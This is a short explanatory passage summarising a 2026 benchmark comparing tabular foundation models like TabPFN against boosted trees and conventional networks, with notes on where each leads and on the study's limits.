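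*Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 data sets, chosen by hand from 1,128, and tunes the trees and conventional networks. Foundation models lead on small tables and wherever new cases resemble the old ones. Trees and conventional networks lead on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on "grouped" data, where new cases come from a group absent from the training data, such as another hospital. The contributors include staff of Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, so the results unfavourable to foundation models are more credible. The result for large tables partly reflects a practical limit, because two of the three foundation models did not run on them and were assigned the scores of a standard random forest (an average of many trees).

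On tabular data, conventional networks have no general lead over step functions. Only networks that learn in context have a clear lead on small tables, and they have already been trained on other data, whereas a boosted tree is trained from scratch on each table. TabPFN's lead therefore reflects both its training on millions of synthetic tables and a transformer's ability to learn from them, and neither comparison separates the two effects.
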